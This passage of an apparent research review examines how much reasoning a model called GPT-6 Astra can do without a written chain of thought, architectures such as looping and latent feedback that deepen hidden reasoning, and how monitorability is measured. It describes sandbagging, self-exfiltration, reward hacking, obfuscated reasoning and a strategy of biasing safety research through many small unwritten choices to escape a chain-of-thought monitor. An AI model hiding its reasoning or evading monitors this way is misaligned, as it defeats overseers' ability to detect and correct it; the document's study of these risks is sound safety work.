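Up to GPT-5.5, the time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. The token horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The second interval is narrower partly because it does not include uncertainty in the token counts.

Over four years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 430 if it doubled every 167 days, the low end of the interval, but only about 4 if it doubled every 691 days, the high end. The horizons of individual models are uncertain too, with a 95% interval for GPT-5.5 that runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The team calculated that interval by repeating the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and answers.

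The doubling time was roughly the same when the team used only questions with measured human times, or left out any one model. Across subjects, it ranged from 246 to 387 days. So the growth doesn't seem to come from a single subject or from Claude's estimates of how long people take.

METR's study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most improvements since then have come from written reasoning. That was good for monitoring because people could read the reasoning behind most of the models' new ability. Extrapolating the slower no-CoT trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

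### Astra's scores without written reasoning

On 7 September 2026, the team ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, 31 with short answers and six with longer ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares its scores with GPT-5.5's. Astra scored at least as high on 33 of the 37, and its average was 19.5 percentage points higher. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
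|---|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | Follow a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne | Keep track of what different people believe | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few examples with coloured grids | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 1% | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | Find the right move | 34% | 78% |
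| Competition maths | Solve contest problems | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | Solve number-placement puzzles | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | Solve clues | 14% | 24% |
| Kenken | Solve number puzzles with arithmetic constraints | 3% | 15% |

These are short-answer versions of the tasks, so the ARC-AGI scores can't be compared with those on the usual leaderboards, where a model has to produce a whole grid.

Astra's abilities vary widely between tasks. It never fails at ten lookups in a row, yet it scores only 15% on kenken puzzles. Fitting a curve to each benchmark separately gives Astra a horizon of 15 minutes on competition maths and 32 seconds on kenken. A single horizon for the model averages over these differences.

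Scores on identical questions show a large improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra. They are a fairer comparison than the one recommended in a note in the post's appendix, which sets GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes against Astra's median horizon on the only 16 benchmarks that allowed a usable separate fit. The note puts that median at 2 to 3 minutes, although the listed values give about 4. This comparison would suggest hardly any progress because the 16 exclude every benchmark on which Astra is close to perfect, while GPT-5.5's figure pools strong and weak benchmarks.

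### A curve that no longer fits

Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks long enough for it to fail, and the suite has too few. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Under resampling, the median is 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval starts at 13 minutes and extends far beyond the longest task in the suite.

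The fitted slope is only 0.276, so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by 17%. Such a flat curve leads to strange predictions, such as Astra immediately answering a third of all questions that take a person 32 hours.

The team therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The table shows the two curves' predictions, calculated from their published horizons and slopes.

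| Human time | Real benchmarks only | With ten hypothetical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 2 minutes | 77% | 78% |
| 19 minutes | 64% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 52% | 26% |
| 32 hours | 33% | 7% |

The two curves are nearly the same for tasks of one or two minutes, where there is plenty of data, but they diverge for long tasks, where the second curve depends mainly on an assumption. The second curve doesn't fit that assumption well either, since it predicts 26% success at two hours, where the team had entered zero.

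A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* asked what justifies the zeros, since the original curve predicts very different results. The reply was that a curve is uninformative when a model has saturated most of the tasks. Astra already does badly on some puzzles that people solve very quickly, so it would presumably fail at much longer versions of them.

This is plausible for longer kenken puzzles, but extending the suite only with tasks like those is selective. It could also include longer versions of the tasks that Astra has saturated. A model that follows ten lookups without a mistake might manage thirty, and a benchmark of those would raise the horizon. It is easy to believe that a model would score zero on everything that takes a person 32 hours, but the first hypothetical benchmark is set at two hours, where a score of zero on everything is a much stronger assumption.

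The team chose ten hypothetical benchmarks to balance the ten saturated ones and acknowledges that this was a rule of thumb. The table shows the median horizon for other choices.

| Length of the shortest hypothetical benchmark | 1 added | 3 added | 10 added | 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43 minutes | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
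| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

The number of added benchmarks matters more than their length, and there is no principled way to choose that number. Another approach is to leave out the real benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varies. This gives an estimate of 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks that Astra does best.

The team judges that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The 8-minute lower bound is better supported than the 1-hour upper bound. Even with 20 hypothetical benchmarks starting at one hour, the interval begins at 6 minutes. The upper bound comes largely from the hypothetical failures, so the horizon could be longer than an hour.

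At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to 19 would have taken about 2.7 years, and going from 3 minutes to 8 about 1.4 years. Astra came out less than half a year after the trend data ended, so even the cautious estimate of 8 minutes puts it well ahead of the trend. But one model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or this was a one-off jump.

### Why Astra still fails at two-minute questions

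Astra often fails at multi-hop questions such as Subramani's question about Einstein, which would take an informed person less than two minutes to answer. This seems hard to reconcile with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

The two versions conflict less about Astra's 80% horizon, the human time at which it succeeds four times out of five. This horizon is 1 minute on the real short-answer benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with the hypothetical ones added, or 1.1 and 1.8 minutes if tasks with longer answers are included. Both versions therefore predict that Astra will fail at more than a fifth of two-minute tasks. The choice of hypothetical benchmarks makes little difference here, although the intervals still run from a few seconds to about five minutes.

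The kind of task explains more of the difference. Subramani considers multi-hop questions especially hard to answer without writing any reasoning, whereas a maths problem may take a person 15 minutes of calculation, some of which a network can do in parallel. Two tasks that take a person the same time can therefore require very different amounts of serial computation.

Reading time has a similar effect. Astra's longest usable horizon, an hour and a half, comes from a benchmark in which the model judges from an agent's actions alone whether the agent is misbehaving. A person probably needs much of that time to read the record, which a transformer processes all at once. Astra also scored no better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark (54% against 56%), so the long horizon isn't evidence of a new ability to reason without writing.

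In a safety case, the 50% horizon could understate or overstate the risk. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous plan would care about tasks that the model completes even one time in a hundred, and these may be much longer than its 50% horizon. But to avoid discovery, the model would need to succeed far more than half the time, and its 80% horizon is very short.

### Recall, contamination and prompting

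A model can answer a question immediately because it remembers the answer, and the suite includes factual questions. Ward and colleagues accept that their headline number tracks reasoning imperfectly. Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty for factual questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions from A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, the fit gives Astra a horizon of 1.3 minutes, but the 95% interval starts at 50 minutes, above the estimate itself. This result means only that the time a person takes has little to do with whether Astra knows the answer.

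However, better recall cannot explain most of Astra's progress. Its error rate fell from 72% to 8% on ARC-AGI-1, where the model has to infer new rules, but only from 31% to 22% on A-level questions with written answers. The large improvements on lookups, logic puzzles and ARC-AGI suggest that Astra does more reasoning in its hidden states.

Astra might also have seen the test questions during training. When Subramani first heard that it could solve half-hour maths problems without writing any reasoning, this seemed the most likely explanation. Astra's success on newly invented questions largely removed that suspicion and shows that its improvement is real. Ward and colleagues keep their datasets off the internet to prevent contamination, but some of their benchmarks draw on well-known public ones, so contamination could still have inflated some scores in the suite.

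Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which was zero throughout. The model's failures make that count easier to believe, because a model writing hidden reasoning should score much higher than 15% on kenken. Subramani makes the same argument about the hardest multi-hop questions.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also weaker because the models were tested differently. Unlike the other models' prompts, Astra's system prompt told it to answer from "immediate-recall mode" and not to plan or check anything, which helped to draw out immediate answers. Astra also answered each question once, while the others answered each one eight times. The team doubts that either difference matters much, but running GPT-5.5 again with Astra's prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

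Adding filler tokens to the question improved some of Astra's scores, including those in competition maths, and other prompts might raise its scores too. Reasoning models rarely have to answer without thinking, so the format may put them at a disadvantage. The measured horizons are therefore better understood as lower bounds.

### What a model could do with the time

Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough to work out a long-term strategy for gaining power, or to decide to collude with other copies of the model. They expect 25 minutes would allow much more subversion. Their trend projected that models would reach 25 minutes in 2030, but Astra may already have done so.

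But the 25-minute figure for competition maths does not imply the same figure for scheming. The most relevant tasks in the suite ask models to reason about scheming. Astra scored 85% on the open-ended version, up from 36% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on the version with numerical answers, up from 68%. Each version has only about a hundred questions, and a model can do some of its thinking while it writes an open-ended answer. The questions also test whether a model can reason about scheming when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted. Ward and colleagues stress that they measure how much reasoning models could plausibly hide, not how much they actually hide.

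In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hopes that the risk of Astra evading its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", because it has seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text. The no-CoT measurements suggest roughly where that bound might lie. If Astra can solve half of the contest problems that take a person 15 minutes without writing any reasoning, "lower reasoning tasks" include problems that require much more thought than a snap decision.

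### Other measurements since September

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the UK AI Security Institute separately estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, using only maths. The paper's own estimate for competition maths is 15 minutes from the direct fit and 24 minutes from resampling, with an interval from 17 to 41. The two evaluations roughly agree, but both estimates are for maths, where Astra is unusually strong.

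No comparable estimate appears to be public for models released after GPT-6 Astra. Subramani suspects that it may be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning at all, which would make them hard to test this way. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, would be the most useful model to measure. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A longer no-CoT horizon could be one reason. To measure that horizon, researchers would first need benchmarks with problems that take people several hours, because the existing suite is already too easy for GPT-6 Astra.

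## Can hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next?

GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT scores measure what it can work out before it writes anything. A long response takes thousands of forward passes, and a model could hide far more reasoning if each pass could continue where the previous one stopped. An ordinary transformer can do this only to a limited extent. Several newer designs relax or remove this limit, and Astra reportedly uses the one that relaxes it least.

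### What later tokens can reach

Later tokens can use an earlier pass's hidden states through the KV cache, but each layer can read only what lower layers produced. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such results "depth-frozen". The model doesn't cache the top layer's output.

Wang and colleagues write the set of earlier hidden states that layer $\ell$ can draw on at token $t$ as

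$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

where each pair stands for the hidden state at token $t'$ and layer $\ell'$. After 100 tokens, a 32-layer model has computed 3,200 hidden states. Layer 2 of the next token can draw on 100 of them, and layer 32 on 3,100.

Extra tokens therefore give the model more places to work at the same time but hardly lengthen the longest hidden chain of reasoning.

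### Filler tokens

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by giving small transformers a row of dots in place of written reasoning. The dots carry no information, so any benefit has to come from the hidden states the model computes at those positions. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With the dots, the models solved lists that they could not solve when answering immediately. The task suits this setup because a model can check different combinations at different dots and then collect the results. But the models learned to do this only when their training data also contained written reasoning that split into independent parts. Commercial models of the time generally gained nothing from meaningless filler like this.

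The team that estimated GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon found that the model was more accurate on some tasks when they added a count from 1 up to a chosen number after the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, corrected for guessing, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
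| Graduate-level science | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Hash (a coding benchmark) | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Spotting poisoned training data | 52.8% | +5.6 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning about scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

Filler tokens clearly improved Astra's maths score, with a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6 points for the gain at 500 tokens. The gain grew with the number of tokens up to 500 and then levelled off, as we would expect if Astra used the extra positions for calculation until it had enough. On the poisoning benchmark, the intervals are too wide to show whether filler helped. Astra already scored at least 99% without filler on three other benchmarks, including the chained lookups, so filler could hardly raise those scores.

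Oddly, the drop on the scheming questions was largest with only ten filler tokens. The team also added a sentence about the filler to the system prompt, and that sentence may have caused more of the drop than the tokens did. It could also have contributed to the gain in maths, but it can't explain why 500 tokens helped so much more than ten.

If Astra keeps its layers' results separate as an ordinary transformer does, filler should help it with problems that split into parts and do little for long chains of dependent steps. Nobody has reported a filler test on chains hard enough for Astra to fail.

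### Running the same layers again

The simplest way to lengthen the chain is to loop part of the network. Raschka illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It runs each token through all 22 of its blocks, or layers, twice, so a pass applies 44 blocks while the model stores weights for only 22. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 applications. Looping saves memory for weights, but each pass takes about as much computation as it would if every application used a separate block.

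Looping a model's whole stack of layers $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$, and looping only some of the layers increases it by less. As long as each loop keeps its own entries in the cache, looping only adds depth, so monitoring 32 layers run twice is much the same problem as monitoring 64 layers run once.

Looping does make it easier to increase a model's depth after training. Developers have to train a new model if they want a deeper ordinary one, but they may be able to run a looped model for more loops than it normally uses. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written before Astra's release, cites Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model. Its developers trained it with about 32 loops on average and could run it with 64.

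Larger models have so far used fewer loops. According to the post's AI-written survey, the largest published looped model had 20 billion parameters and used two loops. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two, because a third brought a small gain but made training slower and less stable. This is some reason to doubt that hundreds of loops would be worthwhile, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model.

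In one variant, all the loops share one cache, so the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop computed at the previous token. Hidden reasoning can then continue across the whole text, and Sheffield and colleagues calculate that its depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Sharing also saves memory, which gives developers a practical reason to try it. Nanbeige's developers found that it halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

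### Feeding hidden states back as input

COCONUT, a research design from Meta, removes the bottleneck by feeding the model's final hidden state back in as the next input during hidden reasoning, instead of writing a token. Each step adds the depth of another forward pass.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the token and adds the hidden state to it. If $e_t$ is the list of numbers for the token just sampled and $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer hidden state that produced it, the next input is

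$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number on the right into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry in the hidden state remains. This operation adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

Training is harder because each position now needs the previous position's final hidden state, so the model can't simply train on every position of a text at once. Wang and colleagues got around this by running the whole text through the network several times. In each run after the first, every token receives the previous token's top-layer state from the run before. About 75% of training used one run, 22% used two and 3% used three. The model stayed stable over 1,000 feedback steps when training included the three-run portion, but without it the model became unstable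 once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. It also often wrote shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because a model that can keep intermediate results in its hidden states has less need to write them down, but they call the evidence preliminary.

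In November 2026, Xiong, Chen and colleagues proposed a more thorough version, Attention Latent Feedback. They first tested which of a model's blocks was the best source of feedback, and in two models it was a block shortly before the last one. The final state is probably specialised for choosing the next token, which the next pass receives anyway. Their design therefore lets every part of the stack read the previous token's results from its own level and all the levels above it, with learned weights.

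In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 compared with an ordinary transformer and beat the full-bandwidth design at all three sizes tested. Average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in the largest model, with about 1.1% more computation per token. Developers may find the idea hard to resist because the gains, though modest, require little extra computation.

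### Is the reasoning deeper, or only less readable?

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues single out the same design as one that could raise opaque serial depth, the longest stretch of computation with no readable point in it, by a very large factor. Both are right because asymptotic depth and opaque serial depth are different measures.

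Suppose a 32-layer model writes 1,000 tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each token depends on the one before, so the longest chain from the first input to the last output is 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 layers long. The chain passes through a written token after every 32 layers, which divides it into 1,000 hidden stretches of 32 layers each. Latent feedback leaves the total at 32,000 but adds a second path alongside the tokens. A chain that follows this path never has to pass through a written token, so the longest hidden stretch grows from 32 layers to 32,000.

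A monitor can still read the text, but the reasoning no longer has to appear in it. It is as if two people who were solving a problem by taking turns to say one word each began passing a sealed note with every word. They would take the same number of turns, but a listener could no longer count on hearing how they reached the answer.

These figures are for what the design allows, and the trained model seems to do far less. Wang and colleagues found that after three runs over a text, further runs hardly changed the hidden states or the loss. In three runs, information can travel only two tokens along the feedback path. So a computation about three times as deep as an ordinary pass can reproduce nearly all of the feedback's effect, however long the text. But the model was small, and its training never used feedback over more than two tokens at a time. Reinforcement learning on long problems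 could reward much longer hidden chains, and nobody has shown whether a model would learn them.

### Revising a whole block of text

Text diffusion models lengthen the hidden chain in a different way. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of tokens up to 48 times, so later words can influence earlier ones. It passes vectors along with the tokens from one revision to the next. Each vector is an average of the representations of the possible tokens at one position, weighted by their probabilities.

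Engels and colleagues' bounds give DiffusionGemma 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based on if those vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces the depth to about a third of that figure.

To find out which figure applies, they limited what each vector could contain. When it carried only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on maths, coding and science benchmarks. Most of the tokens above the 3% cutoff matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one. So DiffusionGemma appears to pass on mostly guesses about its wording, which a person could follow. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google trained this model and might not hold after a lot of reinforcement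 learning. Sheffield and colleagues count the vectors as unreadable in any case, because their measure depends on the model's design and training method. A diffusion model that passed on only tokens would add hardly any depth by that measure.

| Design | What continues unseen | Longest hidden chain, compared with one ordinary pass |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, with or without filler tokens | Results that only higher layers can read | 1 |
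| Whole stack looped $k$ times, separate caches | The same, with a taller stack | $k$ |
| Looped, one shared cache | Results that return to the first loop | Grows with the length of the text |
| COCONUT | The final hidden state, in place of a token | The number of hidden steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, Attention Latent Feedback | Hidden states, alongside each token | Up to the number of tokens written |
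| DiffusionGemma | Vectors, alongside a draft of the block | 28.6 at most, or 1.1 if the vectors are readable |

### The dispute over Astra

About two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used a form of recurrent depth similar to Huginn's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Wildeford told Kahn that it was "potentially reckless".

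OpenAI replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. People on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability together (TNW, 2026). Two of the paper's lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, made statements similar to Pachocki's.

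His statement calmed some of the critics. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from one sentence that Astra probably runs three or four loops, assuming that a single loop would be somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and disputes The Information's claim that it obscures the model's chain of thought.

Most of the remaining worry is about future models. Several experts told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made the same point to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra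 training, and whether the design made it natural to build much deeper models later. Pachocki didn't answer either question in his statement. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at hidden reasoning, and the no-CoT tests have since shown that it is.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth would be too much. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through text. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that size could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked specialists in circuit complexity, says they agree that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. Astra is evidence for Irving's view, because it can do a great deal without writing text even though it stays far below Roger's limit, if Pachocki's figure is right.

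### Two explanations for the jump

According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's hidden reasoning to general capability and denies that recurrence or training against the chain of thought caused it. This is believable because the number of hidden steps in the star-graph puzzles depended heavily on training, so better training could have taught Astra to use depth that earlier models did not use. Raschka also credits Astra's strong performance mainly to better training methods and data.

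Subramani objects that this is hardly an explanation, because something specific must let Astra retrieve more facts and do more with them before it writes, and a more intelligent model could have done that reasoning visibly. The alternative is that looping gives the model several chances to look up facts. That would help with the problem Biran and colleagues proposed for older models, in which the model computes the first result only after passing the layers that store the second fact. A looped model returns to those layers after computing the first result. In experiments on two-hop questions, looped transformers partly overcome this problem but still generalise imperfectly.

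Repeated retrieval can't fully explain Astra's lead over other models, because the lead is just as striking in arithmetic, where the prompt supplies all the information the model needs. Looping might help there by letting a network reuse one learned operation many times. But *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that on addition and other artificial reasoning problems, a few layers looped several times only nearly matched a network of the same total depth whose layers were all separate. Performance on those problems depended on depth, which looping provided with fewer separate layers.

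Depth alone might be enough. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from open models that 1.3 times as many layers go with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon. If Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors, which Sheffield and colleagues consider possible, its horizon would grow by a factor of

$$2^{\log 2/\log 1.3} \approx 6 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^{\log 3/\log 1.3} \approx 18$$

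Starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes, that gives 19 or 55 minutes, which is within the estimated range for Astra. This match is weaker evidence than it may seem. The post's author has little confidence in the figure of 1.3 because other differences between the models affected the comparison. The author also expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

These explanations are compatible. Loops may have made a second lookup possible while better training taught the model to use it.

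### What would separate them

OpenAI could run Astra with fewer loops and compare how much its accuracy falls on multi-hop and single-fact questions. If it fell much more on multi-hop questions, looping would be responsible for Astra's ability to answer them. This test is reliable only if Astra was trained with varying numbers of loops, because a model that has always run three may perform badly with two for that reason alone. A better test would compare two smaller models with the same depth and training data, only one of which loops. A large gap on multi-hop questions would support repeated retrieval, while similar scores would point to depth or training.

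Outsiders can do part of this. Nanbeige, Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini are all looped models; Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times. Researchers could test such models and unlooped models of similar ability on newly written multi-hop questions. If the looped models did no better, looping would be a less likely cause of Astra's jump. A similar jump in a frontier model known to have no loops would make it less likely still.

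Filler tokens could help rule out a shared cache. If Astra's loops share a cache, extra tokens would lengthen the chain of reasoning, so a long count before the answer should improve its scores on tasks with dependent steps, such as the longest lists in the arithmetic benchmark. If the loops have separate caches, the count should have little effect on those scores.

Pachocki said in September that OpenAI would share more about the architecture. When Sheffield and colleagues published their paper in November, they still had to rely on press reports and his one statement about depth. They say it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. They recommend that companies with secret designs report a model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, calculated the same way for both. That figure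 would show whether Astra is much deeper than the models it replaced. To answer Greenblatt, OpenAI would also have to publish the number of loops and say whether it can be raised.

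## What can a model hide from a monitor that reads its chain of thought?

Some kinds of misbehaviour need no more thought than GPT-6 Astra can do before it writes anything, whatever makes that possible. To fail a test on purpose, a model only has to recognise the question, know the right answer and give a different one. Astra can probably do this without writing any reasoning. To copy itself to an outside server unnoticed, it would have to learn how the network works, get past several controls and react when something goes wrong. Nothing in the tests so far suggests that it could plan all this without writing out its reasoning.

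### Small decisions and long plans

Supporters of monitoring rely on this difference. Besides the bottleneck that forces long reasoning into the text, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) points out that models struggle to leave information out even when told to. If so, a monitor may miss a quick decision but should catch a long concealed project, and the outcomes people fear most seem to involve long projects.

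Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts this limitation in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release. He explains that reading the chain of thought lets a developer monitor the extra capability a model gets from reasoning in text, but that it was never a guarantee against misbehaviour that needs no text.

One objection is that a long project doesn't require a long plan. An agent might run safety experiments for months and, whenever two analyses of the data are both defensible, pick the one less likely to reveal a problem. Each choice takes only a moment's thought, and the agent doesn't need to remember earlier ones because the same network will respond to similar choices in similar ways. After several hundred such choices the research would be badly biased, but no plan would have appeared in the chain of thought because the agent never had one.

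Such an agent is limited, though. It can bias only the choices whose effect it recognises at a glance. If a colleague asked an awkward question, it might need several steps to work out a reply, and that would push it back into text. It also gives the monitor many chances. If the monitor notices each of $n$ decisions with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole series escapes notice with probability

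$$(1-q)^n$$

Over 500 decisions, the chance that the monitor catches nothing is 0.7% if $q$ is 1%, but 61% if $q$ is 0.1%. But the detections are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that accepts a plausible excuse once will probably accept it again. Repetition therefore helps the monitor less than the formula suggests.

Long plans may also need less hidden reasoning than their length implies, because the model only has to keep the incriminating part out of the text, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledged. An agent that wanted to weaken a security system could write much the same analysis of it as an honest engineer would, and hide only its decision about how to use that analysis. A safety argument therefore has to show that the incriminating part alone is too long to hide.

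### Three causes of an uninformative chain of thought

Sometimes the chain of thought leaves out reasoning because the model did it in its hidden states. Of the three causes, only this one is forward-pass computation, and it becomes more common as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

A model can also misreport its reasoning in the chain of thought. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. The influence must have passed through the hidden states. That takes hardly any computation, so a limit on how much computation fits in a forward pass would not prevent it. Pachocki describes a related problem, in which training on very hard objectives teaches a model to distort well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal.

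Finally, training can shape a model's chain of thought to suit whoever reads it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its chain of thought. The paper also warned against penalising what the monitor finds, because the model may learn to stop writing about the hacking but keep doing it.

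OpenAI has a policy against training on the chain of thought for this reason, but has accidentally broken it. It investigated and concluded that the mistake probably hadn't affected monitorability much. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

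Limiting a model's depth might keep more of its reasoning in the text, but it would not make that text honest. Leaving the text ungraded removes a reason to write text that pleases a grader, but a model that can solve the problem in its hidden states still doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed the tests that OpenAI now uses. A model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The researchers know the right answer to that question, so they can score the monitor. There are three kinds of test:

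- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- **Process:** the problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the code cheats its tests.

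A monitor could catch every case of misbehaviour by flagging everything, so the score also has to count false alarms. It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags 16 of 20 real cases and clears 72 of 80 innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.25.

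The researchers can also show the monitor only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or both, and compare the results to see how much the reasoning helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

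Intervention tests are the noisiest because a hint may have no clear effect on the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets in April, along with a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to such cases.

These scores describe models that have not been told to hide anything. They don't show what would happen if a model tried.

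### In March 2026, models could hardly control their reasoning

To hide its intentions, a model would have to control what it writes while it reasons. A study by OpenAI and several universities tested whether models can do this, using a benchmark called CoT-Control. The benchmark pairs ordinary test questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model's controllability is the share of cases in which it follows the instruction.

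Two reports describe models as poor at following instructions about their chain of thought. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the top of the range as about 15.4%. Most of the models scored below 10%, but the same models followed such instructions in 38 to 69% of cases when they applied to the final answer. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it anyway, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used the word four more times.

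Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its controllability score by at most four percentage points. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten, which suggested that the training behind reasoning models was making them easier to monitor. OpenAI titled its post on the findings *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

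The researchers noted that they had not trained any model to control its reasoning and could not explain why control was so poor. They also noted that they had tested whether models could follow instructions, which is different from testing a model that has its own reasons to hide something.

### GPT-6 Astra reversed the result

Six months later, the poor control over chains of thought was gone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compared chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test.

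| Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI | not compared | 48% | 93% |

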